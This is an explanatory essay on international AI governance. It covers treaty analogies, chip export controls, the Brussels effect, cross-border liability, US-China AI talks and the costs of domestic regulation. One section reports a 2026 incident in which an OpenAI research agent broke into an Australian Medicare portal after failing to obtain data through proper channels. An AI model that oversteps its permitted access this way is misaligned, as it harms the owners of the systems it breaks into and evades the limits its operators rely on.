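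The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions only for richer countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and faced no penalty. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But members negotiated their own targets for that period and could leave before it began. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

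Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the Kyoto Protocol's limits were too generous, but that tightening them would achieve nothing unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. A stricter law likewise makes leaving more attractive in the ten-state example.

The Montreal Protocol had other advantages besides its trade restrictions. Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were being developed. American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. Fossil fuels are used to make nearly everything, so a climate treaty that banned trade with outsiders would also hurt its members badly. Barrett doubts that other countries would find such restrictions credible or legitimate, and suggests separate but linked agreements on individual gases instead. Governments could divide up AI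 safety in the same way, starting with a danger they all fear and can define, such as models that help people build biological weapons.

### Chips, cloud computing and market access

An AI treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol would need something that non-members want and members can withhold. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, because a few companies in the United States and friendly countries dominate their design and production.

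The United States already restricts sales of these chips to China, but inconsistently. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. On 16 November the department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

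A country could escape Montreal's trade ban by joining the treaty, but China cannot obtain the best American chips by making its developers run safety tests, because Washington is withholding the chips to protect its lead. The chip controls may slow Chinese developers down, but they give them no reason to be careful. To give them one, the United States would have to offer chips in return for verified precautions, which would help its main competitor catch up.

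Restricting chip sales may also give the US less leverage over time, because it encourages China to make its own chips. President Trump, who wants to sell China only older chips, said "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, because it was developing its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the US will keep its leverage for a while.

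Any agreement would need inspections. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them much as members of the Montreal Protocol could count CFC factories and shipments. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia is starting to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. But a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for, so inspectors would also have to establish whether a data centre was training a new model or serving customers, and whether it was doing part of a larger job spread over several sites. Records from the chips and the electricity supply could help with both questions.

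It would be much harder to verify that the developer had tested the model properly. Inspectors would need access to the model or its test results, and a government might suspect them of stealing its secrets. Once the model is trained, someone could carry copies of it out of the building on a few hard drives.

A chip is hard to take back after delivery, which is one weakness of chip controls, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Cutting off access only works against developers that rent their computing power, so a state with its own data centres can avoid it.

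The EU can make the precaution a condition of selling in its market without any other government's consent. In the running example, the precaution costs the developer $80 million more than it saves. A developer that makes more than $80 million a year in profit from European customers would rather take the precaution than leave the market. People outside Europe would be safer too. Lawyers call this spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect".

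The effect is weaker for precautions that a developer can take for Europe alone, such as blocking certain requests from European users. It also depends on sales in Europe. A Chinese developer with no European customers has no such sales to lose, and a company may use its most dangerous model internally for months before selling it to anyone.

### Suing across a border

Victims can sometimes act when their governments can't. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The case did not go ahead. A court would have had to decide whether it had power over an American company, which country's law applied, and whether OpenAI was responsible for what its chatbot had written.

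The difficulties grow with the number of companies involved. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives patients bad advice. The patients can probably sue the local company, but it is unclear whether they could also sue the American developer, which is more likely to have the money to compensate them. Insurance can cover their losses only in countries with well-developed insurance markets.

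A victim who wins in their own country's courts may still not be paid. If the developer has no assets there, the victim must ask a court to enforce the judgment in a place where the developer does have assets. California's courts will usually enforce a foreign award of damages, but the state's law on foreign judgments excludes fines. Courts in other countries may refuse to enforce either.

States have settled some of these questions in advance for nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a reactor is strictly liable, and victims normally bring their claims in the country where the accident happened. The Paris Convention now provides at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's state and €300 million from the members together. This €1.5 billion total would cover about 3% of the $50 billion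 accident in the running example.

Tran notes that until the late 1980s, an accident in a country that belonged to one convention did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. It paid its neighbours no compensation, and some of them compensated their own farmers for contaminated food.

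An AI convention would also have to decide who counts as the operator. A reactor's owner is easy to identify and usually rich. If the law made the company that deploys an AI system pay for all the damage, the bill might go to a start-up that could not have prevented the accident. The original developer would have more money to pay and would be best able to fix faults in the model itself. Tran expects mistrust between the United States and China to make any such agreement hard to negotiate, and many of the people whom their developers could harm live in neither country.

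### The breach of an Australian government portal

An incident in Australia in June 2026 showed how little a country can do about a foreign developer's accident. OpenAI had asked one of its internal agents to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme. It read some internal files and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

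Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released in November:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing earlier tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
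| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare's services read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern" and said investigators would also ask why Australia's own systems had noticed nothing. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency and decided to move the data to a safer website. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that Albanese warned of legal consequences. By early December, no prosecution, fine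 or lawsuit was publicly known.

Each available legal route had a problem. Australia's criminal code covers hacking from abroad but, like the American law against hacking, requires intent. Australian privacy law allows fines of A$50 million or more, but the agent does not seem to have taken personal information. A negligence claim might be more likely to succeed, as in the Hugging Face case. But the government called the damage relatively minor, so it could expect to recover little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the portal.

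Australia could also have stopped buying OpenAI's products or restricted their sale. But it is a modest market for OpenAI, and Washington had already criticized its rules on American technology companies. A trade dispute with the United States could easily have harmed Australia more than the breach did.

The breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. If that law required developers to report such incidents within a few days, it would deal with the delay that angered Albanese most. Australia could enforce the law against companies that do business there, but could do much less about a developer with no customers or staff in the country. It would also still have to rely on the developer noticing the breach.

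### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, a first attempt at warning each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Officials had already held a first discussion during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

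The texts do not specify which incidents count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. He added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. A government cannot pass on a warning it hasn't received, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

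Even without enforcement, each side has some reason to use the channel. If an American agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Washington would badly want Beijing to know that the shutdown was not an attack. Neither side has the same reason to report an accident that stays inside its own laboratories, and a report might reveal how advanced its models are.

The dialogue was due to continue in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear from public reports whether the dialogue held a separate session that month.

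Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should launch a major military operation by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be, although he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit.

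In terms of the ten-state example, the two governments have agreed to the warnings but not yet to a law, even a weak one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still thought talking could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Do strict rules hand the lead to rivals?

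Without a treaty, a government must decide whether to regulate its own developers anyway. The usual objection is that regulation would only slow its own companies while foreign ones carried on. Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so a long delay could matter. The race models support the objection, because in them a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If a less careful developer then built the most powerful system first, the world could be worse off than without the rule.

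The objection is much weaker for accidents that a country's own developers would cause. Suppose four of the five developers in the running example are American and the fifth is Chinese. An American law requiring the precaution would cut the yearly chance of at least one accident from 9.6% to 5.9%. If the Chinese developer took more risks to try to catch up, its chance of an accident would have to rise from 2% to almost 6% to cancel out that reduction.

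The law could also be worth its cost even if only the benefits to Americans are counted. If a quarter of the harm from an accident would fall on Americans, the precaution at each developer saves them $125 million a year and costs $100 million. A large country therefore has more reason to act alone than the small states in the treaty example, which each bore only 9% of the harm.

How much a rule hurts competitiveness depends on what it requires. Two weeks of testing would use up little of a six-month lead, but a year's pause would erase it. Better security may even lengthen the lead by preventing rivals from stealing technology they can't build themselves. If Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, as Bessent believes, the United States probably has time for more testing than the usual objection implies.

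Domestic rules are least effective against weakest-link risks, such as misuse that a free Chinese model already makes possible. Developers could also move abroad to escape a strict law. Trump announced in November that he would penalise companies that try to build data centres outside the United States. This would make moving harder, although he wants to keep the industry at home rather than make it safer.

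A country that regulates first can also give its companies a reason to want a treaty. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. By 1986, American producers feared that Congress would impose further limits on them alone, and they supported international controls. An American AI developer that already had to pay for the $100 million precaution would likewise gain if its foreign rivals had to pay for it too.
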